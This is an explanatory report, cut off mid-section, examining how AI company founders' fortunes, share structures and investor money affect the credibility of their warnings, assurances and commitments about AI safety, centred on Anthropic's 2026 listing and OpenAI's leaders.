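# Founders' wealth, investor money and the credibility of AI companies' safety claims

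## Background: who owns the AI companies and what they say about safety

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a San Francisco company that builds the AI model Claude. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026, and by that afternoon Forbes put his fortune at $22.7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that he warned the same day of severe hazards from AI, including misuse, economic disruption and loss of control over the systems. In its prospectus, the document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

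A founder who says that the product behind his fortune could be catastrophic seems to speak against his own interest, and people usually count that in a speaker's favor. But customers and investors can also take the warning as a sign that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and a reputation for caution may itself be worth money. The Los Angeles Times notes that critics question how much Anthropic dwells on disaster while presenting itself as the safety-minded answer. Similar doubts arise about any company that sells advanced AI and also tells the public how dangerous or safe it is.

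### The companies and their owners

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The six most relevant to this report are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organization. It later adopted a hybrid structure that could take commercial investment because the cost of advanced models was rising sharply, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its shares do not trade publicly, so figures on who owns it are incomplete. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the stake of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, though later funding may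 have reduced both. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has no direct stake. Greg Brockman, his co-founder and OpenAI's president, has a stake that was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI took a first step toward a stock market listing in June, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), but later postponed the plan.

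Anthropic split from OpenAI in 2021. Its seven founders had worked at OpenAI and doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The largest outside owners are now Amazon, with 14.7% of the shares, and Google, with 13.7%, but neither holding carries votes, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Each founder owns far less than either company. But together the founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

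The remaining four are part of, or grew out of, businesses that already made money in other ways. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta pays for its AI work largely with advertising revenue. Elon Musk's xAI belongs to SpaceX, his rocket company, which raised about $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and is run by the fund's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng.

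OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases of founders giving safe AI development as a reason for starting a company. DeepMind's founders also talked about the dangers of AI before Google bought the company in 2014, and Musk warned about AI for years before he started xAI. Meta and DeepSeek did not enter the field on safety grounds. This history affects who draws the most criticism, because critics can hold a company to the promises it has made. A company that has promised little can therefore look consistent without being any safer.

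### Why they need outside money, and what the investors get

Training and running frontier models takes more computing capacity than founders can pay for themselves. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total computing commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, and notes that Anthropic still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments out of the $141.1 billion it had raised by the end of June. So the company has needed capital mainly to pay for future computing, and much less to cover past losses. Even a company as rich as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to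 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

Investors supply this money in exchange for ownership. In an invented example, a founder starts with 8 million shares, or units of ownership, and the company sets aside 2 million options for employees. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The company then holds a funding round, in which it creates new shares and sells them to investors. A venture fund pays $50 million for 2.5 million shares, or $20 each. Multiplying $20 by all 12.5 million shares and options gives the company's valuation, $250 million. Some years later, the company sells another 2.5 million new shares at $100 each in an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public.

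| Holder | At the start | After the funding round ($20 a share) | After the public offering ($100 a share) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | 8.0m (80%) | 8.0m (64%) | 8.0m (53.3%) |
| Employees' options | 2.0m (20%) | 2.0m (16%) | 2.0m (13.3%) |
| Venture fund | none | 2.5m (20%) | 2.5m (16.7%) |
| Public | none | none | 2.5m (16.7%) |
| Valuation | no price yet | $250 million | $1.5 billion |
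| Value of founder's shares | no price yet | $160 million | $800 million |

The founder's stake falls from 80% to about 53% without the founder selling any shares, because each new share makes the old ones a smaller part of the company. This is called dilution. The founder still ends up five times richer than after the funding round, because the price rose much faster than the stake shrank. Every founder who takes outside money is offered this trade, and it works only while later buyers will pay more than earlier ones did.

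The percentages in the table are fully diluted stakes, which include options and securities that can be converted into shares as if they were already shares. The founder owns about 62% of the 13 million shares that exist after the offering.

Reports on Anthropic's first day of trading gave different values for the company because they counted its shares in different ways. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gave the closing value as $1.27 trillion, while Business Today gave a fully diluted figure of roughly $1.8 trillion. Both are probably right. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are about 14.7% of the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, which implies some 13 billion existing shares. At the closing price of $97.17, those shares are worth about $1.27 trillion. The higher figure also includes employee equity and, it appears,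 notes that investors have not yet converted into shares. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting all of its notes, Infobae reports. Individual stakes are also smaller when measured against the fully diluted total. Amodei kept 3.2% of Anthropic's Class A shares, which the public can buy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but his holding is only about 1.3% of the fully diluted company.

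In a public offering, existing shareholders can also sell their own shares alongside the company's new ones and keep the proceeds. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79.4 billion before fees, while existing holders sold nearly 24 million shares for about $2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). According to WGCU, those holders were the seven founders.

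People who own shares in a company often cannot sell them right away. Employees' equity usually vests, meaning that they earn it over several years, often four, and lose the unearned part if they leave early. Private companies' shares have no open market, so staff often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or an investor offers to buy shares from existing holders at a set price. After a listing, a lock-up may bar insiders and early investors from selling for a fixed period. Amazon, for example, must hold its Anthropic stock for six months to a year, according to Asianet Newsable. During these waiting periods, the holder's wealth depends on what other people will later pay for the shares, and therefore partly on what those people believe about the company in the meantime.

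Cameron reports that Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, compared with an offer price of $83. Many of the staff who test the models and write about their risks, as well as the founders, therefore have a financial interest in the company's share price.

### Three kinds of safety claim

A company's statements about AI safety can be divided into danger warnings, safety assurances and safety commitments, and a financial interest bears on each differently. Companies do not sort their own statements this way, and a single speech often contains all three.

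A danger warning is a statement that AI could cause grave harm, whoever builds it. In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay about what he saw as imminent risks from AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In a passage quoted by Quartz, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to handle it. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks around the start of June, both companies published papers about AI advancing faster than regulation, released new models and filed confidential paperwork to go public.

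AI companies may exaggerate their warnings for commercial gain. Talk of unimaginable power can attract investors, and frightened legislators may write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. With a different audience, companies may instead have an incentive to understate the danger. thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus closely and concluded that it plays danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly, because the company wanted to look as normal as possible to investors. The Los Angeles Times remarked on the unusual length of the same filing's risk factors, which run to 93 pages. Both observations can be true, since a long list of risks can still cover the worst one briefly.

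A safety assurance is a statement that a company's own model or practice is safe enough. Amodei came close to giving one on the day of the listing. He told CNBC, in an interview quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that AI developers used to drive at 60 miles an hour and could now drive at 200, and that Anthropic had in effect chosen 90 while it worked out how to do that safely. The incentive to exaggerate is plainer with assurances, because a company loses business if customers or regulators think its product is unsafe. Assurances are also easy to leave vague. For example, a listener could not check the speeds in Amodei's analogy against anything Anthropic does.

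A safety commitment is a promise to test, delay, restrict or stop under stated conditions. Amodei made one in his listing-day message, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes. He said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems and take as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* reports that Altman said in September that he would slow OpenAI's development.

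The main danger with commitments is that a company drops them later. A promise to wait is easy to make, but once a company is holding back a finished model while a competitor sells a similar one, investors who paid for growth have every reason to ask for an exception. A company's formal documents can also add conditions to a commitment. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, the promise to investors is narrower than the one in Amodei's message.

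A company can say that AI could be catastrophic and that its own AI is in careful hands without contradicting itself, and it might profit from the public believing both. Evidence about one kind of claim does not settle another. For example, a company could be right about the dangers of AI in general and still break its promises about its own models.

### Sincerity, influence and truth

Arguments about these statements often confuse three questions that need different evidence: whether the speaker believes the statement, whether money influenced it, and whether it is true.

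In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the commentator saanyaojha rejects the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and argues that he feels a genuine obligation to describe what he thinks is coming. What people did before they were rich is useful evidence of whether they believe what they say. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety before there were any Anthropic shares to promote. That is a fair reason to think they meant what they said in 2021, but a weaker one for thinking that nothing has changed since.

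A financial stake influences what people say if they would have said something different without it. Quartz observes that Amodei's January essay also reads as a "positioning statement". That can be true even if he is sincere, because a person can believe every word and still have settled on the beliefs, or the emphasis, that suit his company. Looking for dishonesty will miss this kind of influence. A better test is to compare what people say as their financial interests change, or to compare people who know similar things but stand to gain different amounts.

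A speaker's wealth has no bearing on whether a claim about AI safety is true. Someone who sells flood insurance may be right that the river will flood. Where outsiders can measure something, they can set the speaker's motives aside. For example, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to help from AI, the Los Angeles Times reports. Amodei's analogy was going from 60 miles an hour to 90, a 50% increase. He was not offering a measurement, so the finding does not refute him, but it gives a more reliable idea of the pace than his analogy does.

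Any combination of answers is possible. A founder may sincerely but wrongly believe that his lab is careful, partly because the belief is comfortable. A publicist with no interest in the subject may repeat a warning that happens to be correct. The most serious claims, about catastrophes that have not happened and promises that are not yet due, are also the hardest to check directly. Outsiders then have to rely on the credibility of the people making them, so it matters if those people have a $20 billion stake.

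## How much the founders are worth and how anyone knows

A founder's fortune consists mostly of shares, so estimating it requires knowing how many shares the founder holds and what each is worth. For a company on the stock market, both numbers are public. Trading sets the share price, and US rules require the company to report how many shares its directors, top executives and largest owners hold. Private companies have no market price and rarely publish a list of owners. Anthropic was private until October 2026, and OpenAI and DeepSeek still are.

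### How Forbes and Bloomberg estimate a private fortune

Forbes and Bloomberg, the best-known trackers of billionaires, value a founder's stake in a private company in roughly the same way. They estimate what percentage of the company the founder owns, multiply it by the company's latest valuation, and often apply a discount because private shares are hard to sell. For example, a 2% stake in a company valued at $100 billion comes to $2 billion, or $1.6 billion after a 20% discount. They then add the founder's other investments and cash.

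Any input to a wealth estimate can be wrong. FutureSearch (2026) used AI research agents to estimate the fortunes of 148 people in AI, and its notes show where Forbes and Bloomberg disagree. Forbes put Edwin Chen, the founder of the data-labeling company Surge AI, at $18 billion, and Bloomberg put him at $13 billion. Surge had no confirmed funding round in 2026 that would have set a price for the company. Forbes' figure implies that Surge was worth about $24 billion, while Bloomberg valued it at about 13 times its 2024 revenue.

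Valuations also go out of date. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs doubled its valuation to $22 billion at the end of September 2026. In mid-October, Forbes' profile of its co-founder Mati Staniszewski still listed his net worth as $1.8 billion, although his estimated 15% stake was worth about $3.3 billion at the new valuation.

Even a recent valuation is based on the purchase of a fairly small stake. In May 2026, investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, so the buyers of less than 7% of the company set the price that everyone else used to value the rest.

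### The Anthropic founders before and after disclosure

After that May funding round, Bloomberg and Forbes published very different estimates of the founders' wealth. Bloomberg valued each of Anthropic's seven founders at almost $8 billion, assuming that each owned less than 1% of the company, as NDTV reported. Forbes assumed stakes of just over 1.7% and arrived at more than twice as much in *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*. Across all seven founders, the estimates differed by about $60 billion. Both used the $965 billion valuation, so they differed almost entirely because they assumed different stakes. Anthropic declined to tell Forbes the actual stakes.

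Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, which made it possible to check. Dario Amodei held about 240.6 million shares, according to Mint. The price per share in the May round follows from a figure in FutureSearch's notes, which give the first closing price on the stock market, $97.17, as 1.65 times the May price. That makes the May price about $58.90, and Amodei's shares were worth

240.6 million × $58.90 ≈ $14.2 billion,

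or about 1.5% of the company. Forbes had been about 17% too high and Bloomberg about 44% too low.

This calculation applies an October share count to a May price, and Amodei's holding could have changed in between. But he would have needed only about 136 million shares in May for Bloomberg's figure to be right, and about 282 million for Forbes'. Neither is likely, because his October count is so close to his co-founders' counts.

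The estimates converged once the share counts were public. On the first day of trading, Forbes estimated Amodei's wealth at $22.7 billion and Bloomberg estimated each founder's at about $24 billion, a difference of around 6%. FutureSearch's estimate for Amodei, $23.3 billion, fell between them.

Ben Mann's case shows how much the precision of these estimates depends on the prospectus. Mann is often called Anthropic's eighth co-founder, but the size of his stake is still unknown. FutureSearch puts his fortune at $7.9 billion to $22 billion and Amodei's at $22 billion to $25 billion, and gives each range an 80% chance of containing the true figure. Both men own Anthropic shares at the same price, so nearly all of the extra uncertainty about Mann comes from not knowing how many he has.

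Disclosed share counts still need some care. Amodei's excludes 4.6 million shares, worth about $450 million at the first closing price, that he votes on behalf of the charitable fund that owns them. His sister Daniela's includes some options and stock that belong to her husband. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* lists the 242.3 million shares Jack Clark held before the offering. He held 238.9 million after it, according to FutureSearch. These differences are a few percent at most, far smaller than the errors in May.

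### What the stock market did to one fortune

Anthropic planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each but raised the price to $83 because demand was strong. Amodei kept 237.3 million shares after selling a small part of his holding in the offering. The table tracks the value of those shares.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of Amodei's shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May funding round | about $58.90 | $14.2 billion (on 240.6 million shares) |
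| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $19.7 billion |
| November 19, first close | $97.17 | $23.1 billion |
| November 25, low during trading | $73.85 | $17.5 billion |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $25.3 billion |
| December 1, close | $110.76 | $26.3 billion |
| December 3, high during trading | $122.18 | $29.0 billion |

AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the November 30 price, and finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026) gives the December 1 price. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports the November 25 low and the December 3 record.

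The value of Amodei's shares rose by about $11.5 billion from November 25 to December 3, so any figure for a founder's wealth needs a date. The $22.7 billion that Forbes reported on the first afternoon was a good estimate, but it was out of date within days.

Because nearly all of the fortune is in one stock, the effect of a price change is easy to work out. At the December 1 close, a 10% move is $11.08 a share, and

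237.3 million × $11.08 ≈ $2.6 billion.

The stock rose 15.9% on November 30, which added about $3.5 billion to the value of Amodei's shares.

### Paper wealth, saleable wealth and cash

All the values in the table are paper wealth, which is the number of shares multiplied by the current price. Saleable wealth is the part the owner is free to sell now. Cash is what the owner has already received for shares sold. A founder can be among the richest people in the world on paper and have only a small fraction of that amount in saleable shares or cash.

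The founders have sold very little of their stock. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering at $83, for about $280 million before tax, which was 1.4% of Dario Amodei's holding. He and Daniela Amodei had also sold shares in tender offers in June 2025 and April 2026, according to Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*. The amounts are not public, so $280 million is a minimum for what each of those two has received. FutureSearch's estimates of their fortunes include money from the offering but not the tender offers, so they may be slightly low.

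The founders cannot sell much more for some time. Sloan says their lock-up lasts up to a year, and FutureSearch puts it at 365 days. But according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the prospectus allowed directors, officers and staff other than the founders, along with some other shareholders, to sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day and roughly 1.6 billion within 76 days.

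On the December 1 figures, Amodei had about $26.3 billion on paper and at least $280 million in cash before tax. He could sell little or none of his stock on the exchange before late 2027. The cash is only about 1% of the paper figure, but it is more than almost anyone could spend, so a fall in Anthropic's share price would not affect how he lives. A 10% fall would still cost him about nine times as much as he made in the offering.

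Even after the lock-up ends, the founders could not count on selling all their shares at the market price. Together they hold about 1.67 billion shares, around 1.7 times as many as Anthropic and its founders sold in the public offering. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that large sales by insiders, or even the expectation of them, could push the price down. The market price is a good guide to what a founder would get for a million shares but a much weaker guide for 200 million. The figures here include the 80% of their equity that the founders have pledged to give away, since they can revoke the pledge.

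### The other founders

OpenAI has published nothing comparable to Anthropic's prospectus, and the best evidence about its founders' stakes comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided most of its early money, sued the company in 2024, claiming it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. In May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland, California, rejected his claims because he had waited too long to sue. Musk's lawyers had questioned OpenAI's leaders under oath about what they owned, to show how rich the change to a for-profit business had made them. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul* gives the main figures.

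The table compares them with the best available figures for the other people who founded or run leading AI companies. The estimates are FutureSearch's, with its 80% ranges in brackets.

| Person | Holding | Value | Type of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 237.3 million shares | $26.3 billion on December 1 | Company filing and market price |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | OpenAI stake | Nearly $30 billion | Sworn testimony |
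| Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI | OpenAI stake | About $7 billion | Sworn testimony |
| Ilya Sutskever | About 21% of Safe Superintelligence | About $6.7 billion | Estimate |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Stakes in Helion, Stripe and Cerebras; no direct OpenAI stake | $1.7 billion, $633 million and about $25 million | Sworn testimony |
| Sam Altman | Whole fortune | $3.4 billion ($2.8–7.0 billion) | Estimate |
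| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | About 80% of DeepSeek, plus his hedge fund | $44 billion ($36–56 billion) | Estimate |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder | Alphabet stock and private stakes | $1.8 billion ($0.7–4.2 billion) | Estimate |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Mainly SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Tesla | More than Liang | Estimate; both companies are listed |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Mainly Meta shares | More than Liang | Estimate; Meta is listed |

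FutureSearch checked its results against Forbes and Bloomberg and corrected those that looked wrong, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that all three are right. Its ranges are more useful than its central estimates because they show how little outsiders know about some of these holdings.

Brockman's testimony is stronger evidence than any outside estimate, since he knows what he owns and lying under oath is a crime. He also testified that he had put none of his own money into OpenAI (Newsday, 2026). But his figure of "nearly $30 billion" is rounded and depends on a private valuation. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, it implies a stake of about 3.5%. Even after he testified, Forbes and Bloomberg both put his whole fortune near $25.5 billion, which fits a stake of 2.5% to 3%. They may have applied a discount because he cannot easily sell, or used a different share count. By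 October, OpenAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, which would make a 3.5% stake worth about $49 billion before dilution.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate investor, put $13 billion into the company from 2019 to 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial that Microsoft had aimed for a return of $92 billion. In October 2025, the stake was worth $135 billion.

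Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left to found a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, and kept his OpenAI equity, so about half of his fortune still depends on OpenAI. The other half is less certain because it is based on an April 2025 valuation of Safe Superintelligence.

Altman still has no direct stake in OpenAI. He said in an interview published in October 2026 that his only exposure was a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment with Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He called going without equity a mistake that had damaged trust in him. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman had urged him to take equity when they were setting up the company's ownership, and that Altman's OpenAI salary is about $76,000 a year.

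Altman's wealth comes from other investments, some of them in companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest is Helion, which is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. In court in May, Altman valued his stake at $1.7 billion. In June, Helion raised money at a valuation of $15.5 billion, which would make his roughly one-third share worth about $5.2 billion. FutureSearch calculates that his investments add up to $7 billion to $9 billion at face value, but Forbes lists him at $3.2 billion, apparently because it discounts private holdings steeply and subtracts tax on shares he has sold. Both figures could be reasonable, since the higher one is closer to what his investments would be worth if he could sell them all at the latest prices, and the lower one is closer to what he might get for them.

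Liang Wenfeng appears to be the richest person whose fortune comes mainly from AI. His company, DeepSeek, had no outside investors until June 2026, when its first funding round valued it at $52 billion to $59 billion. Before that, estimators had no price to work from. Bloomberg estimates his fortune at $37.9 billion, excluding the profits of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Forbes' estimate of about $46 billion seems to use the price of a second round that had not closed by mid-October.

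Hassabis has much less than the others, mainly because he sold early. He owned about 21% of DeepMind when Google bought it for roughly $650 million in 2014, which would have brought him around $137 million. Since then, he has received Alphabet stock as part of his pay, and he owns a small percentage of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. He stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*) and is now Alphabet's chief scientist. FutureSearch also lists an early personal investment of unknown size in Anthropic, which competes with Google's AI business.

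Musk and Zuckerberg are richer than anyone else in the table, but AI makes up less of their wealth. Most of Zuckerberg's fortune comes from Meta's advertising business, and Musk's is spread across rockets, satellites, electric cars and AI. Their main companies are listed, so outsiders can calculate the value of their shares, much as they now can for Amodei. But outsiders can't easily work out how much of that value depends on AI, because neither Meta's AI division nor xAI has its own share price.

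## How a large stake could influence what founders say

People who distrust founders' statements about safety usually point to a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person's private gain could influence a judgment that others rely on. Their argument has four steps:

1. Founders get richer when their company's share price rises.
2. Some statements and decisions about safety move the share price.
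3. People's judgments tend to drift toward whatever benefits them.
4. So listeners should give founders' statements about safety less weight than the same statements from someone with nothing to gain.

The argument starts from simple arithmetic, at least for founders who own shares (Sam Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI). Its claims about share prices and human judgment need more evidence. The argument is not an accusation of lying, and it does not imply that the founders' statements are false.

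### Whether safety decisions move the share price

In an early version of its prospectus, Anthropic said its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and reduce the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This warning is weak evidence of how large the effect would be, because companies list possible risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

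Measuring the effect would be difficult. Anthropic's shares had traded for only two weeks by December 3, and the price had fallen 8.77% on one day and risen 15.9% on another. If a statement about safety moved the price by 1% or 2%, nobody could reliably separate that effect from everything else that moved the price that day.

It is also unclear whether a safety decision would raise or lower the share price. Holding back a model loses sales, but releasing a dangerous one could cost far more. Suppose a delay would cut the share price by 5% and prevent an accident that would cut it by 40%. A founder who cared only about the price would choose the delay if the chance of an accident were above 12.5%, because 12.5% of 40% is 5%. At a 3% chance, the same founder would release the model without delay. Members of the public might still want the delay, since much of the harm could fall on people who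 own no shares.

So a financial interest can favor caution, but it is least useful for preventing the worst outcomes. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so an accident that killed a million people would cost them no more than an ordinary bankruptcy.

### What a delay would cost Dario Amodei

Amodei kept 237.3 million shares after the public offering. Suppose that Anthropic delayed a model and its shares fell 5% from the offer price of $83, or $4.15 each. He would lose

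237.3 million × $4.15 ≈ $985 million.

He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If he honors the pledge, the causes he would have supported bear about $788 million of the loss and he bears about $197 million. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO* cites a regulatory filing that lists a slightly larger remaining holding of 238.7 million shares, including those in trusts, which would add about $6 million to the loss.

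Most people would find it very hard to ignore a personal loss of $197 million, but Amodei would still have about $3.7 billion in shares after giving the rest away, plus his cash from the offering. Ordinary trading also sometimes costs him more than the delay would. On Anthropic's second day on the stock market, the share price fell by $8.52, which cut the value of his shares by about $2 billion.

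The 5% figure is hypothetical, and a longer halt could cost much more. If stopping work on new models halved the share price, the loss would be about $9.8 billion before the pledge and $2 billion after it. A founder could therefore be willing to delay a model by a month and still find reasons to oppose a halt lasting years.

### What the 80% pledge changes

In January 2026, all seven Anthropic founders made public their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated at the time that each was worth about $3.7 billion, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. Amodei wrote that he was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and that wealthy people had an obligation to help solve it. Other employees also promised to donate shares, and Anthropic said it would match their gifts.

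Each founder's pledge was worth about $3 billion on the January estimate. By December 1, 80% of Amodei's shares were worth about $21 billion. Keeping the pledge had become roughly seven times as expensive, so doing so would now be much stronger evidence of his priorities than making it was.

The founders can still back out of their pledges, which Anthropic's prospectus describes as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding, Sloan reports. Earlier promises by billionaires give some reason for caution. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have signed the Giving Pledge, which asks the very rich to give away most of their wealth, but critics say many signers have not followed through, according to Fore.

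Even if the founders give away everything they promised, they will keep their majority of the shareholder votes. That majority lasts as long as they together hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they owned when Anthropic listed, and the pledge would leave them with 20%. The votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom Anthropic's independent trust does not choose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders would also keep the status that comes with running one of the world's most valuable companies, and someone who enjoys being consulted by presidents has a reason to keep the company ahead of its competitors.

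Founders will also decide where the money goes. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities are already talking to AI company employees as potential donors. Many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement particularly interested in causes that mainstream donors overlook, such as wild animal welfare.

This gives a generous founder an unselfish reason to want a high share price. In the example above, the delay costs Amodei's chosen causes $788 million. If he thinks that money would save lives, he may mind losing it more than losing his own $197 million. The pledge is therefore decent evidence that the founders are not mainly after luxury, but much weaker evidence that they don't care about the share price.

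### Lying, motivated reasoning and selection

A founder's stake could affect what the public hears through deliberate deception, motivated reasoning or selection.

In sworn evidence for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, accused Altman of deliberate deception. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. This is one witness's account, and she now runs another AI company. If she is right, a founder without direct equity made a false statement about safety, so owning shares in the company can't be the only reason founders would do so. Ambition, rivalry or outside investments could have the same effect.

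Motivated reasoning means judging evidence less strictly when it supports a welcome conclusion. Suppose that a safety test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. The founder accepts a pass straight away but asks the staff to repeat the test after a failure, in case something went wrong. If the two runs are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes rises from 20% to

20% + (80% × 20%) = 36%.

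The founder can then truthfully announce that the model passed its safety test, and asking for a second run might look like extra care.

Selection changes who is left to speak for a company. Imagine a company of 100 people, 30 of whom think its work is too dangerous. If 20 of the 30 leave, the share of worried staff falls from 30% to 12.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in this way, but they stayed in the industry by starting a competing company.

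Anthropic appears to be trying to select staff who care less about money. Fortune (2026) says the company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Amodei has reportedly worried about whether the company can keep employees who are committed to its mission with so much money at stake. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had honestly answered "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0". The question probably puts off some people who only want money, but most candidates can guess which answer the company prefers.

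The differences affect which remedies would work. Punishing false statements discourages lying, but it does nothing about a founder who sincerely believes a test result that staff obtained on the second attempt. Companies could reduce that problem by deciding before testing how many runs to allow and what result would stop a release, but neither this nor punishing false statements would bring back the people who left.

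### What drug trials suggest

The best-studied parallel is in medicine, where researchers have generally found that drug trials paid for by manufacturers are more likely to favor the sponsor's product than trials paid for by others. This can happen without anyone inventing data, because a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, measure the outcomes its drug is most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

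AI companies similarly often decide which tests to run on their own models, when to stop testing and which results to publish. The medical evidence therefore supports some suspicion of their safety assurances, especially when outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

Bias may not explain all of the difference between drug trials. Manufacturers prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, so their trials might succeed more often even if everyone involved were impartial. Researchers can investigate this because there are many trials, often of similar drugs, with results they can count. There is no comparable set of statements about AI catastrophes, from both billionaires and people with no shares, to check against what happened.

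The parallel is also much weaker for danger warnings. A drug company almost always gains from a result that makes its product look good, whereas a warning that AI could kill everyone might attract investors or frighten customers away. Evidence that sponsors tend to get favorable results does not show whether an AI company gains more by warning of catastrophe or by downplaying it.

### Greg Brockman's journal

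Outsiders can rarely see what founders were thinking about money when they made an important decision. In Musk's lawsuit, however, his lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who testified that he had written it only for himself, according to Mint's *The secret diary that Has spilled into the Musk vs. OpenAI feud*.

In September 2017, OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and its leaders were negotiating with Musk over a possible for-profit company. Brockman wrote that this was their only chance to get away from Musk and wondered whether Musk was the leader he would choose. He then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), he added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In November, under the heading "our plan", he wrote, "It would be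 nice to be making the billions".

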